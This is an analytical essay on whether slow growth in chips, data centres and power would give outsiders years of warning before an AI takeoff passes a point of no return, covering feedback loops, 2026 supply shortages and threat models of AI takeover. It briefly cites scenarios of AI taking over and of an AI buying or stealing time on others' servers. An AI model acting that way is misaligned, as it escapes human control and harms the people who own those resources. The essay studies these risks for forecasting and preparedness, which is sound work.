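# Warning time in compute-bound and software-only AI takeoff

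## What drives AI progress and how it could speed itself up

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Some researchers think AI could improve itself very quickly by writing better software for chips that already exist. Others think progress would soon stall without more chips, which someone has to manufacture, house and power. Some software changes take a day, while a chip factory takes years to build, so which view is right affects how much warning the rest of the world would get.

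### Compute and software

AI improves when developers use more computing power ("compute") or find better software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the effect of compute with two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 was more or less a scaled-up GPT-2, trained with more compute and more text. Yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Developers can get more compute when they spend more money or when hardware researchers design chips that do more work per dollar.

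"Software" here means nearly everything else, including the model's structure, the algorithm that trains it, later fine-tuning, prompts, and "scaffolding", which is ordinary code around a model that lets it use a web browser or work alongside other models. It also includes data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that better data may explain most of what people usually call algorithmic progress.

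To put a number on software, researchers ask how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same capability. If it needs a third as much, software efficiency has tripled. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combines this with the physical quantity:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

If a laboratory trains a model with 4 times the compute of its predecessor, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, the new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute. It should be about as capable as a model trained with the old methods and 12 times as many operations. Davidson also splits physical compute into the money a developer spends and the operations each dollar buys, so effective compute can rise through bigger budgets, better chips or better software. In this accounting, a twelvefold gain in software efficiency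 raises effective compute as much as using twelve times as many chips, and the idea of a takeoff without new hardware depends on that equivalence.

The software term seems to be growing fast. Epoch AI's essay puts the gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide because few developers publish how much compute they used and the estimates rely on doubtful statistical assumptions.

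The formula itself also has a problem, because it treats a software improvement as reducing the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. To do equally well, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If this pattern is general, some apparent software progress depends on growing compute, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get that progress. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>, so I would treat the size of the effect as unknown.

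 They are better evidence that the effect exists than of how much it matters for the largest models.

### What a laboratory does with its compute

AI companies use training compute to produce the models they release, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs behind released models. Using stock-market filings, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), and models that were never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run,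 so experiments probably account for a smaller share of actual computing operations than of spending.

Companies spend this much on experiments because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A researcher therefore needs a lot of compute to find out whether a promising idea works, and an AI doing the same research would too.

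Inference compute mostly serves customers today, but once AI can do research, running more copies of a model amounts to hiring more researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that a company with double the compute can then run twice as many copies and also train smarter ones. The same article estimates that if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the output of millions of them. By comparison, probably fewer than 10,000 people now work on frontier AI research.

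### Three feedback loops and their delays

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

The argument leaves open which parts of the machine need redesigning and how long each round takes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) answers both questions by dividing AI development into three loops.

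In the **software loop**, AI takes over the research and engineering inside an AI company. Better methods produce better AI, which finds still better methods. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after that training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, come much faster, and a laboratory could build and test some of them in a day. People still direct the work, but the loop has begun. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. Rising use does not by itself show that progress is speeding up.

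In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the intellectual work of the semiconductor industry: designing chips at Nvidia, improving the manufacturing process at TSMC, and developing the machines that ASML sells to chip factories. The same number of factories then produces better chips. The delay is many months, because although a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, the first batches are tiny compared with the stock of chips already in use. Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doubling about every 12 months, from which Davidson and colleagues infer that matching the existing stock would take about a year. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which by the same reasoning cuts the delay to about nine months. A company could shorten it further by putting a larger share of new chips into its biggest training runs.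 Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, because the new machines have to be built and installed before they can print chips.

In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories. The extra chips are used to train AI that designs better robots. This loop has a delay of years because a new factory takes that long to build.

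Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data to automate them. Much chip-making knowledge passes from master to apprentice in firms that AI companies do not control, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robotics, an area where AI has progressed slowly. The forecast order could be wrong, but the software loop would probably still take effect first. Even if AI took over chip research and software research on the same day, several rounds of better software could come before better chips arrived in quantity.

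If each trip round a feedback loop doubles an AI system's capability, a three-month loop multiplies capability by 16 in a year, while a twelve-month loop only doubles it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of one trip the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines how explosive progress can be. The paper retells a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each trip had a fixed minimum time, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite at a finite date.

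Generation times range from decades for a successor to the light-based technique that prints the most advanced chips, to months for better training methods, to seconds for better scaffolding. The shortest loops seem less alarming than their speed suggests, because an AI agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding leaves the underlying model unchanged. Forethought expects such an agent to run out of improvements quickly.

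These delays could all change. Davidson and colleagues think early software gains would help shorten the later ones, for instance by making factories faster to build. That is plausible, but it relies on technology nobody has yet, whereas the current delays are documented.

### Compute-bound and software-only takeoff

A **software-only takeoff** accelerates through software gains alone, on a fixed stock of compute. For the software loop to sustain it, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency. Eth and Davidson call this a "software intelligence explosion", and Davidson earlier used "software-only singularity". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) had already described an AI that reinvests its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first". That AI could also buy or steal time on other people's servers, so the scenario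 holds the world's chips fixed but not the AI's share of them.

A **compute-bound takeoff** cannot keep accelerating without more physical compute. AI may still write better software, but the pace comes to depend on the chip technology loop, the chip production loop or both. Compute-bound takeoffs can therefore move at quite different speeds, since getting better chips from existing factories takes many months and building new factories takes years.

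80,000 Hours describes two camps. One, which includes many computer scientists, physicists and philosophers, expects algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The other, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Such figures should be compared with care because authors measure from different starting points. Davidson's 2023 model had a median takeoff of about three years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, so much of that period falls before AI matches human researchers.

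Real cases may mix the two. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software, but they say it would not stay constant in practice. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and by a factor of 3 a year at OpenAI. New chips would arrive throughout any takeoff that began under those conditions, even a software-only one. The two kinds differ in whether the acceleration would continue if chip deliveries stopped. A takeoff can also change from one kind to the other partway through. Software gains might sustain it for a while and then dwindle until better chips arrive, and new chips allow further gains from software written to suit them. The gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios that Davidson and colleagues sketch differ largely in how far software advances before its gains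 dwindle.

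## What warning time is, and the argument that slow hardware provides it

*Warning time* is the time between a sign that an observer can recognise and the point after which a response no longer works. It depends on the sign, the observer and the point of no return. Any of these can change even if AI advances on the same schedule, so the speed of a takeoff does not by itself determine how much notice people outside the AI companies get.

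### The sign, the observer and the point of no return

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the 2023 framework, Davidson considers how long before the point of no return people will get clear evidence, and separates evidence that AI is dangerous from evidence that it will be transformative. The two could prompt opposite responses, since a government that sees only the economic benefits might try to speed up AI development.

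A sign is easier to act on if people have agreed beforehand what it means. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest concrete triggers for revising plans. One is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Another is AI that automates more than half of AI research, though only AI companies can measure this directly. Even good measurements may not show whether growth will run away. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the paper on generation times, Ord concludes that the data could hardly show this when growth is near the border between running away and not.

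Warning time depends on who is observing, because a company's staff may notice a warning sign months before a regulator hears of it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes Thomas Mahnken's four steps for acting on a military warning: someone collects the information, analysts interpret it correctly, decision-makers choose to act, and they choose the right action. At Pearl Harbor, the interpretation step failed. Radar operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

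In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo ends the interval on the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. That day could come years before an AI controls anything. Suppose a company has safely confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals, and rivals will soon build and release their own. If there is no time left to persuade the rivals, it is already too late. Kokotajlo adds that people's influence may fade over several years, leaving no single deadline. Some responses, such as an international agreement, would probably become impossible well before others.

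### Arrival dates, takeoff length and response time

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises a talk with Carl Shulman which concluded that human-level AI would give more warning if it arrived early than if it arrived late. If it comes early because the software was easy, it will need about as much hardware as researchers can afford. Little will be left for extra copies, and growth will have to wait for new machines. If the software is hard and AI comes late, hardware will have kept improving. Developers will then have a "compute overhang", meaning more compute than earlier software could exploit, and can run many copies at once. Sandberg warned that such a breakthrough would find most societies unprepared.

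The early case is weaker now because training a modern model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a human-level researcher can also run a great many. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if running a model still took about as much compute as it does today. That removes much of the reassurance that hardware would limit the number of copies, though these researchers might still run short of compute for experiments.

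The length of the takeoff is more closely related to warning time, but it depends on which takeoff one measures. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, such as economic growth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a takeoff that is slow by this measure may not give years of warning. Davidson points out that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities exist, and Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come years before output first doubles in four years. In that case, an observer who waited for that doubling would have no warning.

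Response time is how long people need to do something useful after a warning. It does not shrink just because AI speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

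Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A year of warning is too short for a legislature that needs two years to set up a regulator, though it is ample for a company to shut down a system if that takes a week.

### Two worlds with the same capability curve

AI capability follows the same curve in two hypothetical worlds. In both, AI matches human researchers in month 0 and passes the point of no return in month 36.

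Two hypothetical AI takeoffs each last 36 months. In the first, the decisive step needs a new data centre that takes 24 months to build, so the developer must start construction by month 12. An observer who understands what the building is for gets 24 months of warning. In the second, the step needs only a new algorithm, which a research team finds in month 35 and puts to use within a month. The discovery gives at most one month of warning, and outsiders get none if the company keeps it secret.

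People in both worlds can also watch the capability curve. Suppose test results in month 20 convince a government to act, and it needs 18 months to do so. Where the algorithm is decisive, it has only 16 months, which is too few. Where the data centre is decisive, a government that recognised the construction in month 12 has 24 months, which is enough time. If the test results had convinced it in month 6, the construction would have added nothing, because warning time starts at the earliest sign that someone recognises. Construction is therefore most useful as a warning when people have failed to draw the right conclusion from what AI can already do.

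The thought experiment fixes the date of the point of no return to isolate the effect of the sign. In practice, slow hardware could also make that date later. Every earlier sign would then give more warning, including signs unrelated to construction.

### The hardware-delay argument

The case for expecting years of warning from slow hardware usually appears in pieces. This reconstruction puts them together as five premises and a conclusion:

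1. Adding compute takes years.
2. Further acceleration requires added compute.
3. Developers cannot get that compute by diverting it from other uses.
4. They have not already ordered it.
5. Outsiders can see it being added and know what it means.

Therefore outsiders get years of warning.

The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that AI cannot reach the point of no return on the compute already available. Showing that acceleration would eventually stall is not enough, because it might stall too late. Ord gives the example of AI that makes progress ten times as fast and then speeds up no further. That would still bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers.

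Two AI safety researchers, Greenblatt and Mallen, come closest to stating the whole argument. They consider whether developers would have to use AI to raise compute production more than tenfold above its existing trend before they could build AI capable of taking over. If so, developers would need new chip factories, whose long lead times would slow the last stage of development. Everyone could also see that AI was transforming industry if OpenAI were selling AI labour to ASML and chip production were soaring. ASML and the Dutch government would gain a say in what happened next.

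Greenblatt and Mallen do not expect events to go this way. If AI that outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, they think there is a 75% chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without such an expansion, and about a 60% chance that it happens without one in practice. They say these estimates are likely to change. They define "takeover-capable" on the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI, and one commenter objected that existing systems might then already qualify. Another definition in the same discussion, closer to the point of no return, is AI so capable that plausible interventions in human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover.

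Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used parts of the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He rejected a fast takeoff because physical infrastructure takes time. A gigawatt of computing needs stable new chips, networking, a building, permits and energy. His reasoning combines slow construction with the need for more compute. In support, he described an attempt at Meta to automate experiments on how it ranks advertisements. The team already had more good ideas than it could test, but it was short of both compute and users to test them on, and more chips would not have supplied more users.

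The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if research labour cannot easily replace experiment compute, a software feedback loop dies out no matter how many AI researchers are added. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

The assumption that nobody has built excess compute in advance appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that shorter timelines probably mean a slower takeoff because there is "less of a compute overhang". In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz also think it plausible that the overhang is lower now than it will be later. They add that a ban on large training runs would increase it, since chips would keep accumulating during the ban.

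These authors mostly infer a slower takeoff without stating that it would provide warning. A reader commenting on Davidson's forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, drew that conclusion explicitly, predicting a "warning" period while very large sums were spent on expanding chip production.

### What is left when one premise fails

Suppose construction takes 24 months and outsiders recognise it on the first day. If all five premises hold, outsiders get 24 months of warning. The table shows what happens when only one premise fails.

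| What goes wrong | Example | Warning left from construction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding compute becomes quick | AI and robots cut the work to 3 months | 3 months |
| AI needs no added compute | A new algorithm is enough | None |
| Developers divert compute | A company moves chips from customers to research in a week | None; the switch itself takes a week |
| Developers ordered early | Construction began 18 months before the takeoff | 6 months |
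| Outsiders miss or misread it | The site looks like any other data centre | None, though the 24-month delay still occurs |

Faster construction does the argument the least structural damage, because warning shrinks only as far as the lead time does.

A company may be able to divert only some of the compute it needs. If research needs ten times its present compute and the company can free up only three times, someone still has to build the rest, although AI will advance further in the meantime. Chip factories can also switch from phone chips to AI chips. AI accounted for about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production when Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, so switching could raise the supply of AI chips several times over without new factories. The new chips would still need data centres, so switching would remove only part of the delay.

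When a company orders hardware early, lead time passes before anyone has reason to watch. Outsiders could in principle count warning time from the start of construction, but even the buyer may not yet know what the hardware will be for. In Patel's 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, Zuckerberg recalled that Meta had needed more AI chips for Reels, its short-video service. It ordered twice as many as it had worked out it needed, in case something came up that it could not yet foresee. Meta later had chips available for large language models, but no observer could have predicted that use from the order, because Meta had not foreseen it either.

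How often developers order this far ahead depends partly on who pays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before expanding further. Orders would then tend to follow evidence of what AI can do. In contrast, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* points to the compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion that OpenAI secured in 2025. The data centres still have to be completed, but their lead time may already have begun.

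If outsiders fail to recognise the construction, it gives them no warning. The developer still has to wait 24 months, however, so outsiders have more time to understand signs from other sources. Staff, suppliers or a government with inside access could also use the time.

The argument is weakest if AI can become dangerous without added compute, because then the time it takes to build hardware makes no difference. Greenblatt and Mallen describe two ways this could happen without a runaway feedback loop. A large algorithmic advance, comparable to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, might make further gains easy for a while. Or automation might give software research a one-time speedup large enough to push AI past the dangerous threshold.

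Relying on the hardware argument could then leave people worse prepared than if they had never heard of it. Copple's account of the 1973 Yom Kippur War is a close parallel. Israel expected 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack. Its intelligence services assumed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles, so they concentrated on Egyptian air power. But Egypt had changed its plan, and it sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. Israeli analysts had also grown used to seeing troops mass at the border for yearly exercises, much as observers could grow used to the routine construction of data centres. Israel called up some of its reserves only on the morning of the attack. Egypt was deceiving an enemy, and an AI company might not be, but the mistaken assumption about hardware would have been dangerous even without the deception.

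## How long it takes to add computing power

The first premise of the hardware-delay argument is that adding compute takes years. The actual time depends on how much compute a laboratory wants. In ordinary times it can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it wants a hundred times its present stock, it may have to wait for someone to build a chip factory.

### The steps and their lead times

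In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long each way of adding compute takes and how large a company's compute investment has to be before that step becomes the main obstacle.

| Step | Investment at which it binds | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
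| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Re-equipping an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These are rough figures. For chip factories, Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly commit the money to somewhere between the first chips and full production. For very large data centres, it gives two to three years in the table but one to three in the text. Its own examples vary more than that. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Epoch AI stayed near the low end because companies can put up several buildings on one site at once.

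Epoch AI derived a rule from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applied the rule to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 at that rate, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen according to the rule.

I would not rely heavily on the five-year slip. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or fewer than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each explains only about two of the five years. Epoch AI gets the rest by letting the delays accumulate as compute grows. Its closing caveat is also inconsistent with its rule that lead times lengthen by a year per tenfold increase, because it says they might lengthen by only 4 months "instead of 8 months". If the slip shrinks in proportion, the trillion-dollar cluster would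 arrive in about 2033 at 8 months per tenfold increase, and in about 2032 at 4 months.

Most of the wait comes from the ordinary pace of growth. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 2.2 ≈ 2.9 years without any added delay, and 3.9 years with a one-year delay. Spending has since sped up. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates have it growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which implies a tenfold increase in 2.1 and 1.7 years, respectively. The predicted slowdown had not yet appeared in spending, though some of that money paid for higher prices.

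A long lead time does not slow growth by itself. A company that places an order every year for delivery two years later still gets a delivery every year. Growth slows if lead times lengthen as orders get bigger, or if investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, and Epoch AI expects both. But even a constant lead time limits how fast a company can respond to a surprise. If AI suddenly made extra compute far more valuable, most of the chips arriving over the next two years would be ones companies had already ordered.

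### Renting, buying and building

Renting chips involved almost no lead time when Epoch AI wrote. Google Cloud, for instance, asked customers to reserve them between six hours and three days ahead. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that they had asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and all were sold out. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Renting only moves chips from one user to another, so once none are spare, a new customer has to outbid someone or wait for a contract to end.

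Buying chips has changed in a similar way. Epoch AI based its half-year estimate partly on Meta, which once waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia chips. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that by September 2026, Nvidia was indicating that supply of its chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. A six-month wait is now more plausible for a buyer already in the queue than for a newcomer.

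Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told a conference in October 2026 that he expected nearly 50 gigawatts of data centres to be under construction worldwide in 2027, about 35 of them in the United States. Li's Chinese account of the discussion, *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at more than $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024. That is at least twice the $10 billion to $30 billion at which Epoch AI's table starts counting sites as very large, so the table's investment thresholds have become outdated faster than its lead times.

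Raising money has become a separate step in adding computing power. Nearly half of the construction demand comes from companies other than the cloud giants, Dylan Patel said, and these companies struggle to borrow unless a cloud giant promises to buy the compute for years. Li reports that some were paying close to 15% on unsecured bonds.

The time needed to get permission to build is also uncertain. Epoch AI noted that federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but expected them to matter less for new chip factories in the political climate of 2025. The political climate for data centres then worsened. In *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*, Sean (2026) reported that Meta's president expected new sites to be harder to build after the November 2026 midterm elections. The bank UBS thought about 30% of the American capacity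 planned for 2028 was at risk of being paused.

### Power

Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI assumed two to three years because it expected demand from AI to remove some of the usual obstacles.

Power equipment is now hard to get. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, reported in August 2026 that utilities and developers were reserving transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage that a site can use, several years in advance. A data centre that needs a new grid connection could therefore wait longer for a transformer than for its building, unless the utility already has one on order. The wait for turbines seems to be similar. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, suggests that technology companies' spending in 2025 was partly for turbines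 and power contracts that would serve data centres between 2027 and 2029. Both sources are weak, but they agree that the waits last years.

Dylan Patel does not expect power to hold back American data centres for long, because developers can install gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells on site and run without a full grid connection. The wait for power then depends on the lead time of the quickest adequate source, which may be much shorter than that of a large power plant.

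TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, reached a similar view by sending its own staff to inspect American data centres and their power supplies. In October 2026 it said the results were good, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the company's earnings call. TSMC profits from optimism about AI, which is a reason to discount its view, but it also has a good reason to check properly, because it spends tens of billions of dollars on factories that would stand idle if its customers had nowhere to plug in their chips.

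### Chip factories

A chip company can expand an existing factory by installing more machines. Many of these come from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Epoch AI estimates that the whole process takes about two years, including the time to install the machines and raise the share of chips that work.

TSMC's second factory in Arizona gives a rough check on that figure. In April, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the building was already complete. In October TSMC was still moving machines in, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, volume production will begin more than a year after the building was finished.

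A chipmaker can also convert machines it already has. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre process, which the latest AI chips use. This is quicker than building new capacity, but it reduces output of the older chips.

Wei told analysts that building a new factory takes two to three years and raising it to full output takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts". His total of three to five years fits Epoch AI's estimate of four to five. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of manufacturing process, build capacity for it and reach volume production.

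One recent announcement seems to be an exception. In October 2026 TSMC said it would build an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than 21 months later. The most likely explanation is that TSMC already had a large complex in Tainan and had begun preparing before the announcement. If so, the actual lead time was longer, and people who relied on the announcement missed the start of it.

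TSMC clearly has the money to expand. It spent $101 billion on capital projects in the three years to 2025, plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone, and had nearly 20 factories under construction in October. But its capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to a report from the same call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park, 2026), and the company still expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Most of its current spending will produce chips in 2028 or later.

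Chiam and colleagues trace the delay to clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. TSMC cannot install machines until it has a clean room for them. The researchers expected this constraint to keep supply below demand for two years.

By the end of 2026, chipmaking equipment was scarce too. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it had prepared with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In October, it called the supply of equipment tight. In December, with the chief executives of ASML and two other equipment makers in the room, Wei told customers that he had no extra wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and blamed a shortage of equipment (Shilov 2026, *'Remember his face'*).

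The chipmaking machines whose supply is hardest to increase are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. According to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel, ASML makes about 70 a year and may make about 100 a year by 2030. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of AI chips needs 3.5 of them. If that means 3.5 machines to make a gigawatt's worth of chips every year, 70 new machines could raise annual output by at most 20 gigawatts, and only if all of them were used for AI chips. Older machines keep working, so total output can grow faster than ASML's production does. But the supply of new machines would soon limit a sudden attempt to double chip output. ASML has announced an expansion, which an analyst on TSMC's July call said was for 2028.

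Switching chip factories from phones to AI used to be a faster way to add computing power. AI took about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production when Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, but Chiam and colleagues estimated that it would take just under 60% of the company's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If AI took all the rest, its supply from those lines would rise by a factor of about 1.7 in 2026 and less than 1.2 in 2027. TSMC could still switch other advanced lines that serve phones, but a much smaller share of its capacity is left to switch than before, which strengthens the first premise.

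### The scarcest input in late 2026

An AI chip has three main parts: a processor cut from an advanced wafer; high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory beside the processor; and advanced packaging, which connects the two with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. A shortage of any one holds up production of the finished chip.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that four American chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging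 and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. These companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

Packaging is still a problem. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing, partly because other companies can do some of the work. But in July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival technology from Intel.

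By November, memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold, according to Intel's chief executive, who said buyers might not get supply even at that price (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron, one of the three large producers, did not expect the first of its new Idaho factories to start processing wafers until around mid-2027. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage because it needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the lithography machines, at SK Hynix, another of the three.

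Shortages of other components may also limit how fast computing power can be added. In October, Dylan Patel named substrates, the small layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board below it, as one of the most critical constraints. The Japanese companies that supply them were expanding cautiously. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom, which helps Google and others design AI chips, was short of wafers, optical components, circuit boards and packaging all at once.

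Memory is the strongest candidate for the scarcest input in late 2026, but prices are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive the increase. Advanced wafers could therefore be nearly as scarce as memory without a comparable jump in price. We can be more confident that the tightest limits were in the chip supply chain, not in electricity or buildings. This affects lead times because developers can find another source of power more easily than another source of advanced chips.

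### How hardware would pace a takeoff

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to combine hardware and AI progress in one calculation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI counts as able to fully automate a job only when it can do the work and there is enough compute to run copies in place of everyone who does it. The supply of chips then becomes the main limit on how many AIs can work.

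Price did not look like much of an obstacle. Davidson noted that a customer could rent an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, for $1 an hour. A common median estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so running the equivalent of a brain would cost about $10 an hour. He added in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, depending on how quickly the industry could raise production, but that he had not analysed how large the effect might be. The shortages of 2026 suggest that it could be substantial.

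Researchers have since revised the approach. Epoch AI built a later economic model, GATE, to calculate how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. The result was $25 trillion immediately. In the essay on lead times, Epoch AI called that result dubious and noted that models of this kind do not explicitly include steps that have to happen one after another. Davidson later moved to the three feedback loops. For questions about warning, the loops are more useful than the 2023 model's single figure for the length of a takeoff, because they tie each delay to something people can check.

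With 2026 lead times, a compute-bound takeoff would speed up in stages. In a hypothetical case, AI can do the work of human researchers at several companies in January 2027, and all the companies find they need much more compute to go further.

- In the first months they can bid for chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory. One company may grow quickly, but the world's stock grows only as fast as its suppliers had planned.
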